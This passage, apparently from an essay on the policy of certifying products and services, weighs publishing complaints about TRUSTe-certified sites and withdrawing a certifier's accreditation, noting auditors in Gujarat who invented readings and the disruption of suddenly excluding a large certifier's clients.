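Edelman also suggests publishing complaints about certified sites. That would have shown how rarely TRUSTe acted on complaints. But rivals could file false ones, and popular products would attract more complaints.

Withdrawing accreditation is a severe threat because a certifier that loses it loses its business. But Gujarat's regulator had a similar power while auditors there were inventing readings. The threat has little effect unless someone checks the certifier's work, so it fits well with repeat testing.

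Using the power would also be disruptive. If a certifier has approved 60 suppliers and they need the certificate to bid, all 60 could suddenly be excluded, including those that did nothing wrong. Officials may therefore hesitate to act against a large certifier. They could instead stop it from taking new clients and give its existing clients six months to pass a new assessment elsewhere, starting with the products that could do the most harm.
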